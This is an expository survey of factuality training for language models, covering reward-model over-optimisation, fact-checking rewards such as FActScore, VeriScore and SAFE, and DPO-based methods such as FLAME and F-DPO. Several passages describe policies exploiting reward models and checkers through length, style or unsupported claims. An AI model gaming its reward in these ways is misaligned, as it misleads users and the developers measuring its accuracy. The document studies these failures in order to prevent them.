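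Developers could also make a reward model more cautious by having it estimate its own uncertainty. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaced the single score with a distribution that developers can sample, so they can use a low estimate instead of the mean. But Wang, He and colleagues designed the distribution to capture disagreement between annotators, and a reward model can be wrong about an obscure fact even if all its annotators agreed.

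### Over-optimisation

Even a good reward model becomes less reliable as a policy trains against it, because the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. *Over-optimisation* is the point at which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

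They used both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell:

best-of-n:  R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d(α − β log d)

- R is the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average.
- d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.
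- α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy, and Gao and colleagues estimated them from their experiments.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, that means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises the proxy score further, but the gold score drops to about 1.16.

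Random errors alone can't explain the drop in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the gold score's variance. Answers with proxy scores 3 points above average will then have gold scores about 2 points above average, so a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. For the gold score to fall, the errors must be worse at high proxy scores, or the policy must find something to exploit, such as the length bonus in the earlier example.

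Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early, because it didn't raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

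*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that correcting for length didn't remove over-optimisation and might worsen it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect.

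The gold model in these experiments represented general human preference, so α and β could be very different for a factuality reward. The gold model could also consistently miss some flaws. A developer training for factuality therefore can't use these curves to choose a safe stopping point, and has to keep checking new answers against reliable evidence.

### Testing the reward model before use

The most direct test of a reward model is to compare its scores with human labels that it didn't train on. The labeled answers should come from the policy that developers plan to train, and the questions should cover topics absent from the reward model's training set.

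Accuracy alone can be misleading when most answers are correct. In the dataset used by *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), 87% of answers were correct, so a reward model that approved everything would have been right 87% of the time. The paper instead measured how well its model found incorrect sentences and how often it identified the least accurate of several answers to the same question. It also helps to sort test questions by familiarity, as Kang and colleagues did, and compare the predicted reward with the true one at each level, because an average over all questions can hide large overestimates on obscure topics.

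Changing only a date or a name in an accurate answer tests whether the reward model's score depends on the fact itself. *RM-Bench* (2024) has a chat section built in a similar way. GPT-4o wrote answers to factual prompts and was then specially prompted to insert errors. People checked both versions, and 183 of the 519 prompts passed. The version described in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) has only 129 chat items, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) inserts one false statement at different places in answers of different lengths, which can show whether a reward model misses errors deep in a long text.

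Reporting a reward model's accuracy separately for pairs where the accurate answer is longer, shorter, or the same length as the false one shows how much the model depends on length. In the earlier example, the accurate answer was longer in 65% of pairs, so a program that always picked the longer answer would score 65% without using the content. It would score zero on pairs where the false answer was longer, and it could only guess on pairs of equal length. Developers can build similar tests for formatting and confident wording.

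**The factuality part of RewardBench 2.** Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 475 prompts from real users for this part of their benchmark. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model has to score the accurate one highest, so guessing gives 25%. Some of the wrong answers contain a model's ordinary mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle errors. The table shows scores for some of the best models overall, including general chatbots used as judges:

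| Model | Factuality | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5 72B | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 77.7% |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 systems, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated, while its *RewardBench* page lists the original as saturated.

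An 8-billion-parameter reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points, though it almost certainly doesn't know more facts. It may be better at comparing answers, but it may also have learned to spot traces that models leave when told to make errors. Some labels could also be wrong. Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models agreed on its label, and people checked a sample, so errors that both models missed could remain. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found questionable labels elsewhere in RewardBench 2, including a safety item that marks refusing to write *Game of Thrones* fan fiction as correct.

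A high score also doesn't guarantee good training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks. Of the six parts of RewardBench 2, factuality had the strongest correlation. But the correlation was weaker for PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity and the most direct test of factual recall among the seven.

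The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Of the 17 reward models used to train policies, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse RLHF results.

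Before a full training run, developers can therefore test the reward model on their own policy with best-of-n sampling. They might have it pick the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers to each test question, then have people fact-check the picks without seeing the scores. If accuracy stops improving at 16 answers while the reward keeps rising, the reward model needs more work, because reinforcement learning will probably exploit the same weakness.

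## Using an automatic fact checker as the reward

Human fact-checking is too slow and expensive to supply rewards during training. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check one short biography, because each contained 26 to 41 facts on average. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that checking a biography took about nine minutes. Training needs many thousands of such checks. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) scored ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts to build a single set of training pairs. At human rates, those 40,000 checks would have cost about $160,000 and taken about 6,000 hours.

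Most recent work uses a *verifier reward*, a score that an automatic fact checker computes by comparing an answer with evidence. Developers still need careful human labels, because they can learn how often the checker is wrong only by comparing its verdicts with those labels.

Developers can switch the checker off after training, so users don't have to wait for a search. But the training doesn't improve the model's knowledge of recent events, because the model never sees the checker's evidence.

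### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model answers a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma like this: "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951. He plays the cello and studied at Harvard. As a student, he practised before breakfast. His playing is deeply moving." A typical checker scores this answer in three steps.

1. **Claim extraction.** A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces "he" with Ma's name. It skips the last sentence, which is an opinion.
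2. **Evidence search.** A search program looks for passages about each claim.
3. **Verdict.** A language model reads each claim alongside its passages and labels it as supported or unsupported.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in Paris | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Ma was born in 1951 | Biographies give 1955 | Unsupported |
| Ma plays the cello | Biographies agree | Supported |
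| Ma studied at Harvard | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Ma practised before breakfast as a student | Nothing found | Unsupported |

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims, so this answer scores 3/5, or 0.6. The claim about breakfast might be true, but the checker counts it against the answer.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore (2023), SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) and VeriScore (2024) established this procedure. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how the three checkers differ.

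| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every fact in each sentence | Every fact, rewritten to make sense alone and filtered for relevance | Only claims that outside sources could confirm |
| Evidence | The subject's Wikipedia article | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Score | Factual precision | Precision combined with the number of supported claims | Same as SAFE |

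For FActScore, Min and colleagues first had people label the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which can search the web. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues then compared several automatic checkers with the human scores. The table gives the percentage of facts that each checker counted as supported.

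| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without Wikipedia passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama 7B with passages and a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A claim must also pass a second test, which masks each of its tokens in turn and estimates how likely the original token is, given Wikipedia.

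Without passages to check against, ChatGPT accepted far too many false claims. For each of the three systems, at least one checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no checker was that close for all three. A checker that is accurate at the start of training could therefore become less accurate as the policy's writing changes.

A close average also doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right, since wrongly passed claims can cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Even a coin flip comes within 9 points of the human score for two of the systems. A reward has to distinguish better answers from worse ones, so accuracy on individual claims matters more. Min and colleagues report that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than Llama 7B did, but that most of its mistakes were passing unsupported facts. A policy rewarded by such a checker could learn to make unsupported claims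 that the checker passes.

**SAFE.** SAFE extended the method beyond biographies. "He was born in 1951" is useless as a web search, so SAFE has a language model rewrite each claim with the missing names, then drop claims that aren't relevant to the question. It also replaced precision with a score called F1@K:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(S/K, 1)

P is factual precision, S is the number of supported claims, and K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for detail. With K = 10, the answer about Ma has P = 0.6 and R = 0.3, so it scores 0.4. An answer with one safe, true claim would have perfect precision but score only 0.18.

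SAFE uses Google, which makes it suitable for checking current information (*HalluLens*, 2025), but developers can use a cheaper source. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search and compared the results with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims, so changing the source affected the unsupported count more.

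Song and colleagues criticise SAFE because its developers tested its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies, so its agreement with people on other subjects is unknown. They also criticise its relevance filter, which removed 11% of the 211 claims in five texts, even though more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

**VeriScore**, by Song and colleagues, drops SAFE's rewriting and filtering steps. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names while extracting claims. It ignores opinions, advice, fiction and personal experiences. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". However, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance filter to save time and money, and the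 filter might have removed some of these claims.

To test the verdicts, three annotators judged 320 claims using the same search results that the checker would see. All three judged 50 of these claims, and they agreed unanimously on 82% of them. Song and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. Its F1 score against the human labels was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure is probably slightly high, because they also used these labels to choose which version of the model to keep. The score measures only whether the model and the annotators read the search results the same way. If the search missed a page that confirmed a claim, both could call the claim unsupported and still agree.

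*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 running the checks.

### How well a checker ranks answers

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether a checker can rank answers, as a reward has to do. Their checker counted the errors in answers that people had already annotated. They ranked the answers by that count and measured agreement with the human ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

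| Model giving verdicts | Unit checked | τ with 5 passages | τ with 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Atomic claim | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | Atomic claim | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Llama 7B | Sentence | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.34 means the checker and the annotators ordered 67% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, about one pair in three would have trained the policy on the wrong preference. The actual training pairs were probably more accurate, because Lin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, and the checker is less likely to misorder answers whose scores are far apart. The test also used the number of errors, whereas their reward was the share of correct claims.

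Checking whole sentences did worse, probably because one verdict has to cover several facts. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one, which was trained differently, so a larger model isn't necessarily a better checker.

### Making the checker fast enough

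Claim-by-claim checking takes a lot of computation. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that VeriScore needs 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verdict model to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. These 60 steps took about 100 seconds.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say checking an answer takes about two minutes. At that speed, checking their 40,000 answers one after another would take 56 days. They cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the steps in parallel. Their program sends all the sentences to the extraction model together, starts every search without waiting for the others to finish, and then sends all the claims for verdicts together. Many copies of Llama 3.3 70B share the work. This doesn't reduce the number of steps, so developers need enough hardware to run them at once.

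For the final evaluation, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues went back to the original VeriScore, partly to check that the policy hadn't just learned to score well on their faster version. But both versions follow the same procedure, so they probably share many errors.

The choice of model also affects cost. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 per answer, which isn't much less than the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid people. The open-weight models that Song and colleagues fine-tuned avoid those fees.

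Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the number of model calls instead. They run a search for each sentence of the answer, then give the whole answer and all the results to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which lists the claims and their verdicts in a single pass. This is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. But the model missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave a different verdict on another 18%. Because the model was trained on VeriScore's output, the correlation mainly shows how well it imitates VeriScore, including VeriScore's mistakes.

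### Checking the whole answer for contradictions

Another way to save time is to skip claim extraction. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a language model the whole answer and retrieved text, and have it look for contradictions between the two. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

They also do all the web searching before training. For each prompt, they search Google using an existing answer from their dataset and save up to ten pages. If they find fewer than three pages, they drop the prompt. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant chunks of the saved pages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the policy's answer. Depending on answer length, this setup processes two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward does in the same time.

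The two kinds of check can give very different rewards. The table compares them on versions of the answer about Ma, assuming that neither check makes a mistake and that the search finds nothing about his practice habits.

| Answer | Share of claims supported | Whole-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0 |
| Birth year corrected | 0.8 | 1 |
| Birth year corrected, breakfast claim removed | 1 | 1 |
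| Breakfast claim only | 0 | 1 |

Claim-by-claim checking gives partial credit and shows which parts of an answer have problems. The whole-answer check gives the same reward whether an answer has one error or ten, and it never penalizes a claim just because evidence is missing. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that partial credit makes a reward easier to exploit, because a policy can raise its reward through small changes in style that cause errors in the checker.

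Pages saved in advance match the existing answer, so they may not cover anything else the policy brings up. Chen, Asai and colleagues accept that the pages won't cover everything, but expect them to expose most wrong answers.

### Where checkers go wrong

**Missing evidence.** In Song and colleagues' test, the annotators found that search results supported 55% of the 320 claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Better searching might not have helped much. When Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims, two were too vague to check, and one was confirmed by reading the full page behind a search result. For the other 12, more searching produced only weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest.

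VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, while a contradiction check accepts most of them. If half of these claims are true, VeriScore would wrongly penalize about 21% of all claims, and a contradiction check would wrongly accept about 21%. A policy trained with VeriScore would therefore learn to prefer facts that many websites repeat, while one trained with a contradiction check could learn to invent details that nobody has written about. Kang and colleagues argue that overly high rewards do more harm than overly low ones, which favours VeriScore's approach, at least when the aim is to reduce hallucinations.

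A checker measures agreement with its sources, so it repeats their mistakes. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. One came from a Wikipedia passage saying that the film *Kick* had won its director several debut awards, while a table on Wikipedia listed only one. Annotators had marked three others wrongly, typically because the information wasn't in the subject's own article. A checker that reads only that article would make the same mistake. Searching the whole web finds more evidence but also brings in less reliable pages.

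Sources can also be out of date. Lin and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, so their checker would have marked a correct statement about a later event as unsupported.

Some claims are ambiguous about whom they describe. For example, one claim in Song and colleagues' test was that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo. Wikipedia has an article about a Jessica Barboza born in Maracaibo, Venezuela, but a Facebook page under the same name lists São Paulo as her home town. The three annotators gave three different verdicts. If the original answer had included a profession or birth date, adding it to the claim might have made clear which person was meant.

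Some claims are hard to check because they can't be split into smaller ones. For example, an answer might state that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the win and the reputation separately without finding any evidence that the win strengthened the reputation.

### Scoring claims by the model's own consistency

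When good sources don't exist, developers can score claims by how consistently a model answers questions about them. Tian and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to extract the claims from a response and turn each one into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question must be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also produce the answer "basketball". They then sample 20 answers to each question from a language model, usually the pretrained version of the one they plan to train, and group answers that mean the same thing. A claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response's score is the average over its claims.

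Scoring a claim by the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest matching group works if a model tends to give varying answers when it doesn't know something, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. But a model that repeats the same misconception every time would get a high score. The score also doesn't depend on whether the original claim belongs to the largest group. If an answer says that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute and 18 of the 20 samples say "the cello", the false claim scores 0.9.

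Consistency scoring avoids retrieval but still takes a lot of compute. An answer with 30 claims needs 600 sampled answers, plus the calls to GPT-3.5. When Tian and colleagues trained models on each kind of score, the scores based on Wikipedia gave better results. Consistency is therefore most useful in specialised fields where developers can't find reliable documents to check against.

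## Training on ranked answers from the model itself

The simplest way to use a checker's scores is *offline*. Developers sample answers from the model, score them once, and train on that fixed set. The checker can then take minutes per answer without delaying training.

### Best answers and ranked pairs

The model answers each question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the checker scores them all. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer to each question, as if a person had written it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this as a first stage of training, keeping the best of ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. If factual precision varies between samples with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will score about 15 points above average. The real improvement is smaller, because choosing the top score also favours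 answers that the checker scored too generously.

Developers can also train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, so that it learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the usual method, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving it for the reward gives

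r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the question. Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy gives more often than the starting model did. Putting this reward into the pairwise loss used for reward models cancels c(x) and leaves

loss = −log σ( β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)] )

- a is the better answer to question x, and b is the worse one.
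- π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) is how much likelier the policy is to give a than the starting model was. Raising it lowers the loss.
- π(b|x)/π₀(b|x) is the same ratio for b. Its term has a minus sign, so lowering it lowers the loss.
- β limits how far the policy moves, as in RLHF. With a large β, small changes in probability are enough to make the loss small.
- σ is the logistic function, as in the reward model's loss.

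Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes a 20 times likelier and b 20 times less likely. The difference is then 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44. In an answer of 200 tokens, a factor of 20 requires a change of only about 1.5% in the probability of each token.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as b's probability falls more. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody scored. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward.

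### Why pairs need similar lengths

Deleting a false claim makes an answer both more accurate and shorter, so the better answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one. Training with DPO can then lower the loss by making the model brief instead of accurate. To prevent this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues required the two answers to differ in length by at most 10%. For each question, they took the qualifying pair with the largest gap in factual precision and dropped the question if that gap was 0.1 or less. This left about 3,700 pairs from 4,000 questions.

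Developers can also change the loss. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a variant of DPO that gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. Neither remedy guarantees that the two answers are equally detailed, since one can fill the same space with fewer facts and more general remarks.

### The first results

Tian and colleagues introduced this approach to factuality in 2023. They requested short biographies of 355 well-known people and asked six questions about each of 200 medical conditions, such as the common symptoms of a stroke. They kept 59 people and 50 conditions for testing. Llama 1 7B wrote ten answers to each biography prompt and six to each medical question. Tian and colleagues scored the answers either with FActScore, which uses Wikipedia, or by consistency. They used every pair of answers with unequal scores and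 did not match the answers for length.

The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B as average numbers of true and false claims per answer. The answers used to train it apparently also came from Llama 1, a closely related model, so they were not strictly its own.

| Training | Biographies: true / false claims | Factual precision | Medical: true / false claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
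| Fine-tuning on unranked answers | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Human preferences (Llama 2 Chat) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO with consistency scores | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

DPO with Wikipedia scores cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions compared with Llama 2 Chat. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Meta trained Llama 2 Chat to handle all kinds of requests, while Tian and colleagues trained their models on the two kinds of question in the test. When they applied the same DPO training to Llama 2 Chat itself, the gains were smaller, with precision rising from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions.

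After training on answers ranked by Wikipedia scores, the model stated more true claims than it did after fine-tuning on unranked answers, so it didn't become more accurate just by saying less. With consistency scores, it stated about one fewer true claim and three fewer false claims per biography.

Tian and colleagues also hired people to check answers from the Llama 1 versions against Wikipedia. Measured precision rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. Sentences also became simpler and less conversational, and some biographies were no longer in chronological order.

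### Better training answers, worse model

In a pilot study for FLAME, their method for factuality training, Lin and colleagues tested whether answers written with retrieved documents, which should be more accurate, make better training data than answers written without them. They had Llama 2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people without retrieval, and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its input. They then trained copies of the model on these biographies and tested them without retrieval on 183 other people.

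| Model | Factual precision | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, closed-book | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Before training, with passages | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its closed-book answers | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on closed-book answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with passages to closed-book ones | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

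In both kinds of training, the model trained on more accurate answers became the less accurate one. The difference is only 2 points for fine-tuning, which may be chance, but 18 points for DPO. After DPO, the model trained to prefer answers written with passages made about ten more claims per biography than before but slightly fewer true ones, so the net increase was entirely in false claims.

DPO can use answers from any source, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* lists as one of DPO's strengths. For factuality, the source evidently matters a great deal, but using the model's own answers is not enough. Fine-tuning on unranked closed-book answers barely changed precision, which improved only when the model was trained to prefer some answers over others based on the scores.

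### Why unfamiliar facts do harm

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when training answers contain facts a model doesn't know. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions. To test whether the model knew an answer, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

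The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Had training stopped there, the unknown facts would have done almost no harm, since removing them from the training set made little difference at that point. With further training the model memorised them, and its accuracy on other questions fell. The relationship was close to linear:

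accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 39.8% when the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned all of them.

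Training also damaged the model's existing knowledge. After 50 passes through a set containing only unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 56% of the test questions that the original model had reliably got right. With early stopping, it correctly answered 96% of them.

When each training set contained only one category of facts, the best results came from facts for which the model's most likely answer was right with some sets of worked examples and wrong with others. Training on these facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts that the model always got right. This may partly explain why training on ranked answers works. A question yields a useful pair only when some of the model's answers are more accurate than others, so ranking tends to select facts that the model knows but doesn't produce reliably.

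Kang and colleagues showed what a model learns from questions it can't answer by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. The model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. Kang and colleagues found the same kind of blind guessing in reward models, and countered it by making the reward model conservative.

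A biography of an obscure painter, written with retrieved passages, might give a birth date, an art school and a first exhibition. If a model trained on this biography doesn't have those facts in its weights, the easiest thing for it to learn is that biographies contain such details. It then makes up a plausible date and school when it writes about someone else without passages. DPO strengthens this habit because it also lowers the probability of the model's own answers.

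This explanation fits the jump in false claims, but nobody has tested it directly. Gekhman and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and left DPO to future work, and Lin and colleagues didn't sort their training facts by whether the model knew them. Copying a more detailed format is a less likely cause, because when Llama 2 7B wrote about the people in the test set, its answers contained slightly fewer claims with passages than without them.

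### FLAME on general instructions

Answers written by people can also contain facts that a model doesn't know. Lin and colleagues therefore changed both stages of a standard training procedure for Llama 2 70B. In the standard version, the model learned from human answers to 3,200 instructions, and then from about 18,000 pairs of answers that it had itself ranked for helpfulness.

FLAME first has the model separate instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the 1,013 instructions that called for facts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answers with answers sampled from the pretrained model, which had five human-written examples in its prompt so that it could copy their form without learning their facts. For the DPO stage, they added 4,211 pairs of answers ranked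 by their fact checker. They dropped any pair whose helpfulness scores differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale, which should stop the model from gaining accuracy by becoming unhelpful.

| Training | Win rate against standard training | Precision on biographies | True / false claims | Precision on other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% |
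| Standard (human answers, then helpfulness pairs) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% |
| Human answers, then factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answers to the standard version's answers. The other factual prompts come from the same set of instructions.

Training on helpfulness pairs made biographies 22% longer and added more than twice as many false claims as true ones. Training on factuality pairs alone reversed that but made the model less helpful. Trained on both kinds of pair and the new fine-tuning data, the model stated slightly more true claims than the standard version and 19% fewer false ones. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the standard version wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME's model wrote a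 short biography.

FLAME mostly limits the accuracy lost in ordinary training. The pretrained model, with a few example biographies in its prompt, reached 53.1% precision, higher than any of the trained versions, though it stated only about 15 true claims per biography. Llama 2 Chat had a win rate of 66.2% but only 33.2% precision. A later attempt to reproduce FLAME, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, confirmed the gain in accuracy but not the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness.

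Sorting the instructions mattered. In a version that started from human answers, applying factuality pairs to every instruction raised precision on biographies from 45.0% to 46.8%, but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. When Lin and colleagues checked only the sentences that the model classed as factual, precision fell to 42.9%, probably because the model often misclassified sentences. Using 5,126 factuality pairs instead of 3,315 made no real difference.

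### Correcting existing preference data

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) started from a public collection of preference pairs instead of sampling answers from the model they wanted to train. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, without searching for evidence. To create more hallucinated answers, they had a language model insert two or three errors into correct ones. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs, including 20,000 with one factual and one hallucinated answer.

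Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes. If a pair prefers a hallucinated answer to a factual one, F-DPO swaps them. For pairs with one answer of each kind, it also subtracts a constant λ from the gap that DPO tries to widen:

loss = −log σ( β(m − λ) )

where m is log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)]. Ordinary DPO nearly stops learning from a pair once m is large. With β at 0.1 and m at 50, the pair pulls on the policy with less than 1% of its maximum strength. Subtracting a λ of 100, the value that Chaduvula and colleagues used, brings that back to over 99%.

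They tested seven models on prompts held out from the same collection and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers.

| Model | Original, held-out prompts | DPO, held-out prompts | F-DPO, held-out prompts | Original, AlpacaEval | F-DPO, AlpacaEval |
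|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
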